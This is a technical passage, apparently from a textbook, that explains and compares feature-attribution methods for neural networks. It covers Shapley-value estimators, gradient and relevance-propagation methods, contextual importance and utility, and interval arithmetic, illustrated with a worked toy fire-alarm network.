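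Lloyd Shapley introduced this formula in the early 1950s to divide the gains of a group among its members. It is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores sum to v(all features) − v(no features).
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- Linearity: the scores for a sum of two functions are the sums of their scores.

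Linearity gives a second way to check the example, because f is the difference of two ReLU units. For ReLU(x3) the scores are (0, 0, 1, 0). For ReLU(x3 − x1 − x2), which is 1 only when the dial is present without either detector, they are (−1/6, −1/6, 1/3, 0). Subtracting the second set from the first gives (1/6, 1/6, 2/3, 0) again.

Each of the other procedures breaks at least one axiom. RISE gives x4 a nonzero score, which violates the dummy axiom. LIME's equal-weight scores sum to 1.25 instead of 1, and occlusion's sum to 2 at (1, 0, 1, 1), so both violate efficiency.

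In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) brought this argument to machine learning and named the resulting scores SHAP. They considered every method that explains an output as a constant plus one number per feature, and reached the same formula from slightly different requirements. One requirement, consistency, is that a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to every set as before.

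These results apply only after a value function has been chosen. Someone who only wants to know whether a sensor is safe to disconnect does not need the efficiency property. Some critics also argue that Shapley values can rank features in a misleading order. This dispute is discussed later, with the definitions of strong and weak relevance.

### Estimating Shapley values by sampling

The formula uses the output for every subset of the features, and d features have 2^d subsets. That makes 16 subsets for the alarm, 16,384 for a sentence of 14 tokens and about a billion for 30 measurements. If v averages over 50 background rows, each subset takes 50 network calls instead of one. The faster exact algorithms for linear models and decision trees rely on the structure of those models, so users have to estimate the scores for a general network.

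The most direct estimate averages a feature's credit over a random sample of orders. Each order takes at most d + 1 evaluations of v. The estimate is correct on average, but single runs can be far off. In a random order, x1 gets a credit of 1 with probability 1/6 and otherwise 0. With 10 orders, the estimate has a standard error of 0.12, compared with a true value of 0.17, and x1 scores exactly zero in 16 percent of runs. Halving the standard error takes four times as many orders, and 1,000 orders reduce it to 0.012.

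KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, uses each evaluation for all the features at once. It relies on the fact that Shapley values are also the solution of a regression problem. They minimise

Σ w(|S|) × (v(S) − v(no features) − sum of φ_i over i in S)²

over all subsets except the empty and the full one, under the condition that the scores satisfy efficiency. The weight of a subset with s features is

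w(s) = (d − 1) / [C(d, s) × s × (d − s)],

where C(d, s) is the number of subsets of that size. This is the same kind of fit as LIME's, but with weights that are largest for nearly empty and nearly full subsets. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's own weights do not produce Shapley values.

The alarm without x4 is small enough to solve on paper. All six subsets have the same weight. By symmetry, let both detectors have the score a, so that efficiency gives x3 the score 1 − 2a. The squared errors are

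- a² each for {x1}, {x2}, {x1, x3} and {x2, x3},
- 4a² for {x1, x2},
- (1 − 2a)² for {x3}.

Their sum is 12a² − 4a + 1, which is smallest at a = 1/6. So the regression gives the same scores as the six orders.

In practice, KernelSHAP solves the regression on a random sample of subsets, so its scores vary from run to run. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, measured the resulting error with tree models, whose exact Shapley values they could compute. They used ten evaluations per feature and divided the squared error by the squared size of the exact scores. On one dataset, the basic version of KernelSHAP had a median error of 0.088, and a quarter of the runs had errors above 0.139. An error of 0.088 means that the scores are off by about 30 percent of their overall size. The version in the widely used SHAP library had a median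 error of 0.016.

One reason is that the library evaluates subsets in pairs. Whenever it draws a subset S, it also evaluates the complement, which contains the features missing from S. In Musco and Witter's tests, pairing reduced the error by a factor of roughly four or more. Researchers used this trick for years without a general explanation of why it works.

*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) splits v into an even part, which is the same for a subset and its complement, and an odd part, which has opposite signs for the two. Only the odd part affects Shapley values. If feature i joins the set P in one order, then in the reverse order it joins the features other than i that are not in P. The resulting changes in the even part are equal and opposite, so they cancel in the average over all orders. Evaluating each subset together with its complement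 lets the regression separate the two parts and keeps the even part from distorting the scores.

### Newer estimators and learned explainers

Musco and Witter's LeverageSHAP changes how KernelSHAP samples subsets. It picks a size from 1 to d − 1 uniformly at random, then a random subset of that size, whereas KernelSHAP draws very small and very large subsets more often. Musco and Witter prove that, with high probability, a number of evaluations roughly proportional to d log d is enough for a fit close to the best possible. On average, LeverageSHAP's error was about half that of the SHAP library's version of KernelSHAP. The guarantee for the scores themselves is weaker because their error also depends on how closely the best linear function matches v, so strong interactions between features still make the estimates worse.

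Other recent estimators replace the linear function with a more flexible one. RegressionMSR, from Witter, Liu and Musco's (2025) *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, fits decision trees to the sampled values of v and computes the trees' Shapley values exactly. Because the trees don't match v perfectly, it also estimates the Shapley values of the remaining errors and adds them to the trees' values. Its error was up to 11 times lower than that of sampling orders and up to 3.4 times lower than LeverageSHAP's. *ShaplEIG* (2026) explains that without this correction, a tree-based estimate is not guaranteed to approach the true values even with unlimited evaluations.

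Fumagalli and colleagues instead use trees to choose which interactions to include in a regression. Their estimator, OddSHAP, draws paired subsets and includes only the most important interactions among odd numbers of features. They compared eleven estimators on eight problems, with about 100 evaluations per feature, and OddSHAP had the best average rank. But RegressionMSR had slightly lower errors on the two neural networks, one for film reviews and one for images.

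One estimator in the same comparison assumes that groups of five or more features never interact. It had the lowest error on one of the tree problems, but on the film-review network its error was more than twice that of sampling feature orders. Fumagalli and colleagues found that interactions this large are mostly negligible in trees but not in neural networks. Results from tests on tree models, such as those of Musco and Witter, may therefore not fully apply to neural networks.

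Some users need only the ranking of the features. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) combines LeverageSHAP's weights with another formula for Shapley values. It drops the requirement that the scores sum to the output, since adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking.

All these estimators start again for each new instance. A learned explainer moves the cost to a training phase, after which one pass through a second network produces the scores. Earlier explainers often learned to imitate another method's scores and could take over its biases. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, train theirs on the classifier's own responses:

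1. The explainer scores the pixels of a training image, which puts them in an order.
2. The classifier runs on copies of the image with more and more of the top-ranked pixels removed, and on a blank image with more and more of them added.
3. Training adjusts the explainer so that the class probability falls quickly in the first case (deletion) and rises quickly in the second (insertion).

Sorting pixels gives no usable gradient, so Schinagl and colleagues replace the sorting with a smooth approximation during training. The trained explainer runs without calling the classifier, although the user can add a few refinement steps for a particular image. Each classifier needs its own explainer, and training the explainer requires access to the classifier's gradients.

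In the alarm example, an explainer trained toward this goal may get perfect scores and still rank the second detector below the thermometer that isn't connected. The order x3, x1, x2, x4 gets the best possible result in both tests, because removing x3 silences the alarm at once, and adding x3 and x1 turns it on. The order x3, x1, x4, x2 gets the same result.

### Choosing a procedure

The table compares the procedures on the alarm. The scores for x2 equal those for x1. LIME weights all samples equally, and RISE and Sobol use on-off masks.

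| Procedure | Evaluations for d features | x1 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | d + 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| RISE | One per mask, usually thousands | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| LIME | One per sample, usually thousands | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Sobol, total index | N(d + 2) | 0.27 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Shapley, exact | 2^d | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0 |

Exact Shapley values are usually practical to compute for up to about 15 features. Fifteen features have 32,768 subsets, which a small network can process quickly in batches, and the result has no sampling error. Occlusion scores are worth reporting too, because they take almost no extra computation. A feature with a clearly nonzero Shapley value and an occlusion score of zero, like x1, probably has a substitute among the other features.

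With dozens or hundreds of features, sampling is unavoidable. LeverageSHAP is a reasonable choice when only a few evaluations per feature are possible, and RegressionMSR or OddSHAP when about a hundred are. Users should run any estimator several times with different random seeds. If two features change places between runs, the estimates are not precise enough to rank one above the other. Repeated runs show only the random part of the error. A later section covers methods that compute guaranteed limits on Shapley values.

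For images, the first decision is how finely to divide the picture. The 16 cells of a 4 by 4 grid have 65,536 subsets, which is few enough to compute exact Shapley values for a single important image, though each score then covers a large area. Sobol indices suit finer grids and took half as long as RISE. A learned explainer is worth training only to explain the same classifier's predictions for many images.

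Occlusion has had mixed results in tests that remove pixels in order of their scores. Fel and colleagues found that the class probability fell more slowly with occlusion's order than with a random one on all four image networks they tested. In a similar test, Petsiuk and colleagues found occlusion only moderately worse than RISE. The two teams used different software and networks, and the size of the square may also have mattered.

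Fel and colleagues found the opposite for text. They ran the same kind of test on 1,000 film-review sentences, and occlusion, which removes one word at a time, beat every other method they tried, including Sobol indices. They attribute this to their masks, which removed half the words on average and so often deleted the few that carried the sentiment. When they changed the masks to remove far fewer words, the Sobol scores did about as well as occlusion. Random masks for short texts should therefore remove only a few words at a time.

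## Scores from gradients and backward passes

Scoring features by replacing them can take thousands of network calls for one image. Someone who has the network's weights can instead score every input in a single backward pass from the output. Training software already computes gradients this way. The methods below change where the software computes gradients or how it passes them from layer to layer.

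### The slope at the instance

The gradient is the list of slopes ∂f/∂xi. Each slope is the rate at which f changes when xi changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. For a ReLU network, a backward pass computes all of them in four steps:

1. Run the network on the instance and note which ReLUs have a positive total.
2. Start with the value 1 at the output and pass it back along each connection, multiplying by the connection's weight.
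3. At each ReLU, keep the value if the total was positive and replace it with 0 otherwise.
4. Add up the values that arrive at each input.

In the fire alarm at (1, 1, 1, 1), ReLU(x3) is on and passes 1 back to the dial x3. The other unit, ReLU(x3 − x1 − x2), has input −1 and passes back 0, so the gradient is (0, 0, 1, 0). At (0.3, 0.3, 1, 1) both units are on and their contributions to the dial's slope cancel, so the gradient is (1, 1, 0, 0). The dial now scores zero, although turning it to 0 would lower f from 0.6 to 0.

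To make a saliency map, Simonyan and colleagues take the absolute value of each slope and keep the largest of the three colour values at each pixel. They used these maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 contest. Their error rate was 46.4 percent, compared with 29.9 percent for the winner, but their network was trained only on image labels, without object locations.

Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's value, xi × ∂f/∂xi, and keeps the sign of the product. In a ReLU network without biases (added constants), these scores sum exactly to f, because doubling the whole input doubles the output. For the input (0.3, 0.3, 1, 1), the scores are (0.3, 0.3, 0, 0), which sum to 0.6.

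Biases break this property. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a unit that computes ReLU(x − 10). At x = 10.01 the output is 0.01, but x gets a score of 10.01 and the constant accounts for the remaining −10. When x is just below 10, its score is zero.

Multiplying the gradient by the input also makes image maps look sharper, but some of the sharpness may come from the image itself. An edge between black and white can appear in the map even if the gradient has no edge there (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017, *SmoothGrad*).

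### Noisy slopes

Gradient maps of images are usually speckled. Smilkov and colleagues changed an image by an amount too small to see and found that the slopes for a single pixel fluctuated strongly, while the network kept predicting the correct class. The alarm's gradient jumps in a similar way. Moving from (0.49, 0.5, 1, 1) to (0.51, 0.5, 1, 1) raises f only from 0.99 to 1 but changes the gradient from (1, 1, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1, 0).

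SmoothGrad averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the instance:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x + noise),

where ∇f is the gradient and the noise is normally distributed. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the alarm's average scores are about (0.51, 0.51, 0.49, 0) before the jump and (0.49, 0.49, 0.51, 0) after it. At (1, 1, 1, 1), however, each detector still gets only 0.002, since noise of this size rarely turns the second ReLU on. SmoothGrad removes jitter but can't see past a flat region much wider than the noise.

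Smilkov and colleagues, who judged the maps by eye, recommend noise of 10 to 20 percent of the pixel range and saw little change beyond 50 samples. The scores don't generally sum to the output. Sarpong and Commey show that averaging signed slopes gives the exact gradient of a blurred version of the network. Averaging the absolute values of the slopes, which is also common, doesn't give that gradient.

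*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes it as uncertain whether the speckle comes from the network or from the method. If the network's gradients do vary this much, a speckled map correctly shows how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, while SmoothGrad shows its response to larger ones.

### Integrated Gradients

A feature can have a slope of zero at the instance even if it produced the whole output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the slope is zero. Their method, Integrated Gradients, averages the slope along the straight line from a baseline b to the instance x:

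IGi = (xi − bi) × ∫ ∂f/∂xi (b + α(x − b)) dα, for α from 0 to 1.

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The exact scores sum to f(x) − f(b), since adding up the small changes along a path gives the total change. In practice, software approximates the scores by averaging the gradient at 20 to 300 points on the line. If the approximate scores don't sum to f(x) − f(b), the user needs more points.

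For the alarm with a baseline of zero, every point on the line has the form (α, α, α, α). The dial's value α is always below the detectors' sum 2α, so the gradient stays constant and Integrated Gradients gives (0, 0, 1, 0). In any ReLU network without biases, the gradient is constant along a line from zero. Integrated Gradients then gives the same scores as gradient times input, so one call is enough and using 300 adds no information.

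The Shapley values for the same instance and baseline are (1/6, 1/6, 2/3, 0). Both sets of scores sum to 1, so this axiom is no basis for choosing between them. Sundararajan and colleagues found that the two methods also disagree for the minimum of two inputs, and called a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". They prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to interchangeable features. Shapley values average over many paths, each switching on one feature at a time, so the proof doesn't rule them out.

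The choice of path matters only when features interact. If the dial rises to 1 first and both detectors then rise together, the detectors get 0.5 each and the dial gets 0. Keeping the straight path but moving the baseline to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives the same scores, because the dial is again at 1 while the detectors rise.

### Do generated paths help?

The straight line from a black baseline to an image passes through darkened copies of it, which the network may never have seen in training. Several recent methods use generative models to create a curved path of more realistic images. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, point out that these methods also replace the black baseline with a noise image, so an improvement could come from either change.

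They tested the noise image and the curved path separately on three image datasets and two classifiers, a convolutional network and a vision transformer. First they kept the generated noise image but replaced the curved path with a straight line. With a diffusion model as the generator, the straight line was significantly better in 33 of 48 comparisons and worse in 3. With a second generator, PixelDiT, it was better in 10 and worse in 13. They then gave each picture a noise image generated for a different picture. This helped in 33 of 96 comparisons and hurt in 7, so matching the noise image to the picture seems unnecessary.

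Integrated Gradients averaged over 16 random noise baselines needs no generator and worked at least as well overall as PixelDiT paths. It ranked first among 15 methods on seven of nine measures. When Kavak and Wachinger removed pixels in order of their scores, the area under the curve of the class probability was 0.09 with random noise, 0.14 with PixelDiT paths and 0.26 with a black baseline (lower is better). Gradient times input had an area of 0.20, better than the black baseline, and used one gradient calculation instead of 100.

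The size of the gap to the black baseline may depend partly on the test, which replaced removed pixels with the dataset's average colour. That colour is closer to the average of the noise than to black. This matters less for the comparison with generated paths, which also start from noise. The study did not cover methods that build paths inside a variational autoencoder, another kind of generative model.

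### Passing relevance back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the output f(x) and divides it among the units of each earlier layer in turn. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require that every layer's relevance add up to the same total. Their basic rule gives each unit i a share of the relevance of unit j in proportion to what it contributed:

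Ri = Σj [ai wij / (zj + ε × sign(zj))] × Rj,

where ai is the output of unit i, wij the connecting weight and zj the total that unit j received. The small number ε prevents division by zero. Biases and ε absorb some of the relevance, so the input scores may sum to less or more than f(x).

At the input (0.3, 0.3, 1, 1), with ε = 0, the alarm's output is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The first ReLU has a relevance of 1, all of which goes to the dial. The second has a relevance of −0.4, which is split into −1 for the dial and 0.3 for each detector. The dial's two shares cancel, so the relevance scores are (0.3, 0.3, 0, 0), the same as gradient times input.

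Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) prove in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that this rule equals gradient times input when every nonlinear unit is a ReLU. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) recommends computing it as gradient times input, because that requires no division or ε. The equivalence fails with sigmoid units. A sigmoid outputs about 0.5 when its total input is near zero, so dividing the output by that total can give very large scores.

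Other LRP rules treat positive and negative contributions differently. The αβ-rule multiplies the positive shares by α and the negative shares by β, with α − β = 1. With α = 1 and β = 0, it uses only positive contributions. At (0.3, 0.3, 1, 1), only the first ReLU adds to the alarm's output, so the dial gets the full 0.6 and the detectors get nothing. The basic rule gives the reverse, although both rules conserve the total. Bach and colleagues warned that conservation alone does not guarantee a unique or a meaningful result.

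The positive-only rule's scores also depend on how an engineer writes the function. For the alarm's inputs, ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − x3) always gives the same output as the original formula. At (1, 1, 1, 1), the rule gives the dial all the credit in the original network and none in the rewritten one, where the detectors get 0.5 each. Gradients can't differ in this way, because they depend only on the function. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists LRP and DeepLIFT among the methods that fail to give the same scores to networks that compute the same function, while Sarpong and Commey count the standard LRP rules as meeting this requirement. The example shows that whether LRP meets it depends on which rule is used.

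DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, propagates differences from a baseline. It runs the network on both inputs and gives each nonlinear unit a multiplier:

m = (change in the unit's output) / (change in the unit's total).

The Rescale rule uses m in place of the slope in the backward pass and then multiplies by xi − bi. In networks without multiplication between units, its scores sum to f(x) − f(b). Ancona and colleagues found it a good approximation of Integrated Gradients in most of their tests, and it takes much less computation. For the alarm with a zero baseline, its scores again equal gradient times input.

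A second DeepLIFT rule, RevealCancel, handles cases where positive and negative inputs cancel inside a unit. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains that the rule averages the effect of the positive part before and after adding the negative part. In the alarm's second ReLU at (1, 1, 1, 1), the dial adds 1 and the detectors subtract 2. The dial raises the unit's output by 1 if it is added first and by 0 if it is added second, for an average of 0.5. The final scores are (0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0), so a single backward pass can give the detectors credit.

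The table compares the methods for two instances, using a baseline of zero for the methods that need one. The scores for x2 equal those for x1, and the score for x4 is always zero.

| Method | x1 at (1, 1, 1, 1) | x3 at (1, 1, 1, 1) | x1 at (0.3, 0.3, 1, 1) | x3 at (0.3, 0.3, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, basic LRP, DeepLIFT Rescale | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
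| LRP, positive contributions only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| DeepLIFT RevealCancel | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Shapley values | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.3 |

Agreement between the four methods in the second row is not independent evidence, since on this network they do the same calculation.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM scores positions in a late layer of a convolutional network instead of pixels. Such a layer holds many small grids, or feature maps, each of which responds to some pattern in the picture. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes that these maps tend to carry more information about the class than pixel gradients do. The method has three steps:

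1. Compute the slope of the class's logit with respect to every position in every feature map.
2. Average the slopes over each map k to get its weight wk.
3. At each position, compute ReLU(Σk wk × Ak), where Ak is the value of map k there.

Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the image. The result is coarse, and its scores don't sum to the logit. The final ReLU removes evidence against the class. Averaging the slopes can also remove evidence for the class. Suppose a map has the value 1 at two positions, with slopes of 1 and −1. The average slope is zero, so the map contributes nothing, although the first position raises the logit. The variant HiResCAM avoids this by multiplying each value by the slope at the same position.

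Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by multiplying the Grad-CAM heatmap by a map from guided backpropagation, a backward pass that discards negative values at each ReLU. This added detail may have little to do with the prediction. Kavak and Wachinger compared each method's map for the correct class with its map for another class chosen at random, on a scale where 1 means identical. Guided backpropagation scored 0.98 and Guided Grad-CAM 0.86, compared with 0.48 for the plain signed gradient. A later section describes related tests that randomise the network's weights.

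### What transformers required

A transformer divides a text or image into tokens and updates each token by using attention weights to mix in information from the others. Sarpong and Commey cite work showing that quite different attention weights can lead to nearly the same prediction, which is a reason to doubt the weights as relevance scores. Attention rollout multiplies the weights through all the layers, but it still leaves out how the rest of the network processes the information.

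Propagation rules designed for sums can count a product twice, which is a problem for attention because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Ancona and colleagues describe this failure for DeepLIFT with the function ReLU(x1 − 1) × ReLU(x2). At (2, 1), with a zero baseline, the output is 1, but DeepLIFT gives each input a score of 1. Integrated Gradients gives x1 a score of 0.75 and x2 a score of 0.25.

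The second problem is layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean from a token's numbers and divides them by their standard deviation. Doubling all the numbers leaves the result unchanged, so the gradient-times-input scores across this step sum to zero, however large the output is.

One solution is to treat the attention weights and the normalisation statistics as constants, which makes the attention and normalisation steps linear. The scores then explain the prediction given where the network attended, but not why it attended there. A word that only directs attention to another word gets no relevance for doing so. A newer method, AttnLRP, also propagates relevance through the calculation of the attention weights.

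*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) derives backward rules from a game between two players. A path starts at the output, and at each unit the player whose turn it is either stops or chooses an earlier unit to visit. A connection with a negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. An input's score is the weight of the paths that reach it on one player's turn minus the weight of those that reach it on the other's. One version of the game reproduces the gradient exactly, and another reproduces the αβ-rule. Changing the players' strategies gives new rules, such as one that concentrates relevance on the strongest paths.

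The team tested this rule on the vision transformer ViT-B/16 with 565 images. The table shows some of the results, with each method tuned to locate objects. The third column gives the share of relevance inside the object's outline. The last column measures how much of the network's output remains as the top-ranked pixels are changed, so lower numbers are better.

| Method | Seconds per image | Relevance inside object | Output as top pixels change |
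|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.02 | 0.41 | 8.08 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.12 | 0.52 | 7.02 |
| AttnLRP | 0.10 | 0.64 | 6.43 |
| Game-based rule | 0.17 | 0.71 | 7.48 |
| KernelSHAP | 6.71 | 0.57 | 7.50 |

The game-based rule was best at placing relevance on the object but worse than AttnLRP, and even SmoothGrad, at finding the pixels that the output depended on. A network may use the background, so a map that fits the object's outline more closely can explain the prediction less accurately. The rule's advantage in locating objects carried over to a second dataset without further tuning, but it was much smaller on the convolutional network ResNet-50, where the rule scored 0.719 and the best LRP rule scored 0.711.

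### When gradients are enough

The gradient gives the exact answer to a question about small changes, so no other method is needed. Backward passes also suit large numbers of images, where even a few seconds per image adds up. For a vision transformer, AttnLRP is a good first choice. It took about one-seventieth as long as KernelSHAP and did better on the pixel test, although KernelSHAP scored only 80 regions per image and so could not rank pixels finely. For other image classifiers, Integrated Gradients with several noise baselines is worth the 1,600 gradient calculations if an individual explanation matters.

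Replacement methods are worth the extra computation when features may substitute for each other and someone will act on a low score, because Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline can miss substitutes, as the gradient does. Gradients save almost no time when there are few enough features to compute exact Shapley values. For a large image, gradient scores are an unreliable way to choose which regions to remove, because the shortlist would leave out the substitutes users are looking for.

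## Scores from varying one feature over its whole range

Occlusion tries only one replacement value for a feature, and the gradient covers only values next to the current one, so both can miss an effect that occurs at other values. For example, the fire alarm's gradient misses the effect of the dial x3 at (0.3, 0.3, 1, 1). Two methods avoid this by varying one feature over its whole range while keeping the others fixed. Främling's contextual importance measures how far the output moves. *A Set Membership Approach to Discovering Feature Relevance* (Adam and Likas, 2023) measures what share of the feature's values keep the output in a required interval.

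### Contextual importance and utility

Let ymin and ymax be the lowest and highest outputs that the network gives as one feature varies and the others keep their values from the instance x. Let MIN and MAX be the lowest and highest values that the output can take for any input, which are 0 and 1 for a class probability. Främling (2022), in *Contextual Importance and Utility*, defines

contextual importance: CI = (ymax − ymin) / (MAX − MIN)

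contextual utility: CU = (f(x) − ymin) / (ymax − ymin).

Importance is the share of the full output range that the feature can cover when only that feature varies. Utility is the position of the current output within the part of the range the feature covers. A utility of 1 means that no other value of the feature would raise the output, and 0 means that none would lower it.

The terms "importance" and "utility" come from decision theory, where a total score is often a weighted sum. For f = 0.3x1 + 0.7x2, with inputs between 0 and 1, the contextual importances are the weights 0.3 and 0.7 at every instance, and each feature's contextual utility equals its value. In a nonlinear network, a feature's importance and utility both depend on the other features, which is why Främling calls them contextual.

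For the alarm at (1, 1, 1, 1), varying the dial x3 moves f from 0 to 1, so its importance and utility are both 1. Varying the detector x1 leaves f at 1, so its importance is 0. Its utility is 0/0, which is undefined, because no value of x1 is better or worse than another. The same holds for x2 and for the unconnected thermometer x4. Varying x1 and x2 together also moves f from 0 to 1, so the pair has an importance of 1.

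Främling reports the same result for the logical function OR. When both inputs are 1, each has an importance of 0, although the output is 1. This cannot happen with Shapley values, because they must add up to the output. Främling drops that requirement because features in most models depend on each other.

*Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) says the method accounts for interactions between features. In the alarm example, it accounts for the interaction between x1 and x2 only if the user chooses to vary them together. A model with 80 features has 3,160 pairs to try.

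*Contextual Importance and Utility in Python* (Främling, 2024) leaves the choice of groups to the user. For a model that predicts house prices from 80 features, the example groups include "garage" and "basement". Many of the features are strongly correlated, so a feature may have little importance by itself while its group has a lot. To explain a group, the software divides each member's output range by the group's. In the alarm example, the detectors have an importance of 1 as a group, but each has an importance of 0 within it, so the scores within the group don't explain why it matters.

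In *Explainable AI without Interpretable Model*, Främling (2020) applied the method to a neural network that classifies iris flowers by the length and width of their petals and sepals (the leaf-like parts around the petals). The network gave one flower a probability of 0.83 for the species virginica and 0.012 for setosa.

| Varied | Importance, virginica | Utility, virginica | Importance, setosa | Utility, setosa |
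|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepal length | 0.309 | 0.990 | 0.067 | 0.000 |
| Sepal width | 0.278 | 0.880 | 0.044 | 0.130 |
| Petal length | 0.638 | 0.995 | 0.314 | 0.015 |
| Petal width | 0.448 | 0.729 | 0.061 | 0.087 |
| Both petal measurements | 0.903 | 0.809 | 0.408 | 0.023 |

Petal length matters most for virginica and is already close to its best value, while a different petal width would make the flower more typical. The setosa columns show that changing both petal measurements could raise the probability of setosa only to about 0.41. The importances of the two petal measurements sum to 1.086, but their joint importance is 0.903, so these scores aren't additive either.

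### Comparing the utility with a neutral level

Contextual influence turns the two numbers into one score with a sign:

influence = CI × (CU − neutral level).

The neutral level is 0.5 by default, so the score is positive if the feature's present value puts the output above the middle of the range of outputs that varying the feature can produce. Some of Främling's papers double the score so that it runs from −1 to 1, which matters when comparing scores across papers.

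At (0.3, 0.3, 1, 1), varying x1 moves the alarm's output between 0.3 and 1, and the current output is 0.6. The importance of x1 is therefore 0.7, its utility is 0.43 and its influence is −0.05. Its Shapley value with a baseline of zero is +0.15. The Shapley value is positive because the detector's current reading raises the output compared with a reading of zero, while the influence is negative because a higher reading would raise the output further. The sign of the influence depends on the neutral level, and lowering that level to 0.4 changes the influence to +0.02.

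Users can choose the neutral level to suit their comparison. Främling set it to the average survival probability, 0.404, in a model of survival on the Titanic to match SHAP's reference value. The neutral level can also be the utility of the same feature in another instance. Främling compared two expensive houses this way and found that the basement of the more expensive one was about 14 percent better.

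An important feature can have an influence of zero, as with the student's average grade. If every feature has an average value, all the influences can be zero, which Främling calls a "null explanation". The importances still show which features could change the output most.

### Estimating the output range by sampling

Contextual importance needs only the network's outputs. For a numerical feature, the software estimates ymin and ymax as follows:

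1. Run the network on the instance.
2. Run it with the feature at its smallest value and again at its largest value.
3. Run it with random values in between, until the number of runs reaches a preset total, which is 100 by default in the Python package.
4. Take the lowest and highest outputs.

For a categorical feature, the software tries every category. The smallest and largest values come from the user or from the training data.

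If the output only rises or only falls as the feature increases, the output's extremes lie at the ends of the feature's range, and sampling those ends gives the exact output range. Otherwise, sampling can underestimate it. *Comparison of Contextual Importance and Utility with LIME and Shapley Values* (Främling, Westberg and colleagues, 2021) uses the function sin(r)/r, where r is the distance of (x1, x2) from the origin. At (−7.5, −1.5), varying x1 from −10 to 10 moves the output between −0.217 and 0.664. The full output range is −0.217 to 1, so the importance of x1 is 0.724. The peak is at x1 = 0, and the output at both ends is about −0.06. Sampling only the instance and the two ends would miss the peak and give an importance of 0.16.

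Random values easily hit a peak this broad but may miss a narrow one. If the output changes only within 1 percent of the range, away from the ends and the present value, there is a 38 percent chance that 97 random values all miss the change. A user would then see an importance of 0 for a feature that may be able to change the class. With 1,000 samples, the number Främling used for the iris network, the chance of missing it is below 0.01 percent.

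Främling's 2023 tests measured how much the scores change between runs. They used one instance each for a linear model, two boosted-tree models and a random forest. Over 50 runs, contextual influence didn't vary for the linear model and hardly varied for the others. Shapley values and LIME scores varied so much that some scores changed sign between runs. Computing contextual importance was also 2 to 57 times faster than computing Shapley values when Främling averaged each over many instances.

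These tests compare estimators, since exact Shapley values don't vary between runs. Främling also chose mostly instances with average feature values, where the true influences are near zero and a small error can reverse the sign. None of the models was a neural network. Still, the results show that a user who can make only a few hundred model calls gets more repeatable numbers from contextual importance.

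The evidence that the scores are also more accurate is weaker. In the 2021 comparison, contextual influence and Shapley values gave similar results for iris flowers and house prices but differed for an eight-year-old boy on the Titanic. Främling and colleagues judged that Shapley values greatly overstated the effect of the boy's age, because the curve of survival probability against age showed a smaller effect. But contextual importance is defined by that curve, so the two were bound to agree. In the 2023 paper, the Shapley values for the same boy add up to 0.754, although they should add up to the predicted probability of 0.636 minus the average prediction. They may be on a different scale, so their size is not good evidence that Shapley values exaggerate.

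### Calculating with intervals

Sampling can't prove that it has found the highest and lowest outputs. Interval arithmetic gives guaranteed limits by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. An ordinary ReLU network needs only four rules:

- Addition: [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d].
- Subtraction: [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c].
- Multiplication by a weight w: [wa, wb] if w is positive, and [wb, wa] if it is negative.
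- An increasing function such as ReLU: apply it to both ends.

An inclusion function of f takes an interval for each input and returns an interval that contains every output f can produce from inputs in those intervals. Replacing each operation in the network's formula with its interval version gives the natural inclusion function. A fixed feature has an interval of zero width.

The returned interval always contains the true range, but it can be too wide. Take the alarm with x1 = 0.5, x2 = 0 and x3 anywhere in [0, 1]:

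1. ReLU(x3) gives [0, 1].
2. x3 − x1 − x2 gives [−0.5, 0.5], and its ReLU gives [0, 0.5].
3. Subtracting gives [0 − 0.5, 1 − 0] = [−0.5, 1].

The true range is [0, 0.5], because f = min(x3, 0.5). For f to reach −0.5, x3 would have to be 0 in the first ReLU and 1 in the second. Interval arithmetic allows this because it treats each appearance of x3 as a separate quantity. Most networks have the same problem, since each feature usually feeds many hidden units.

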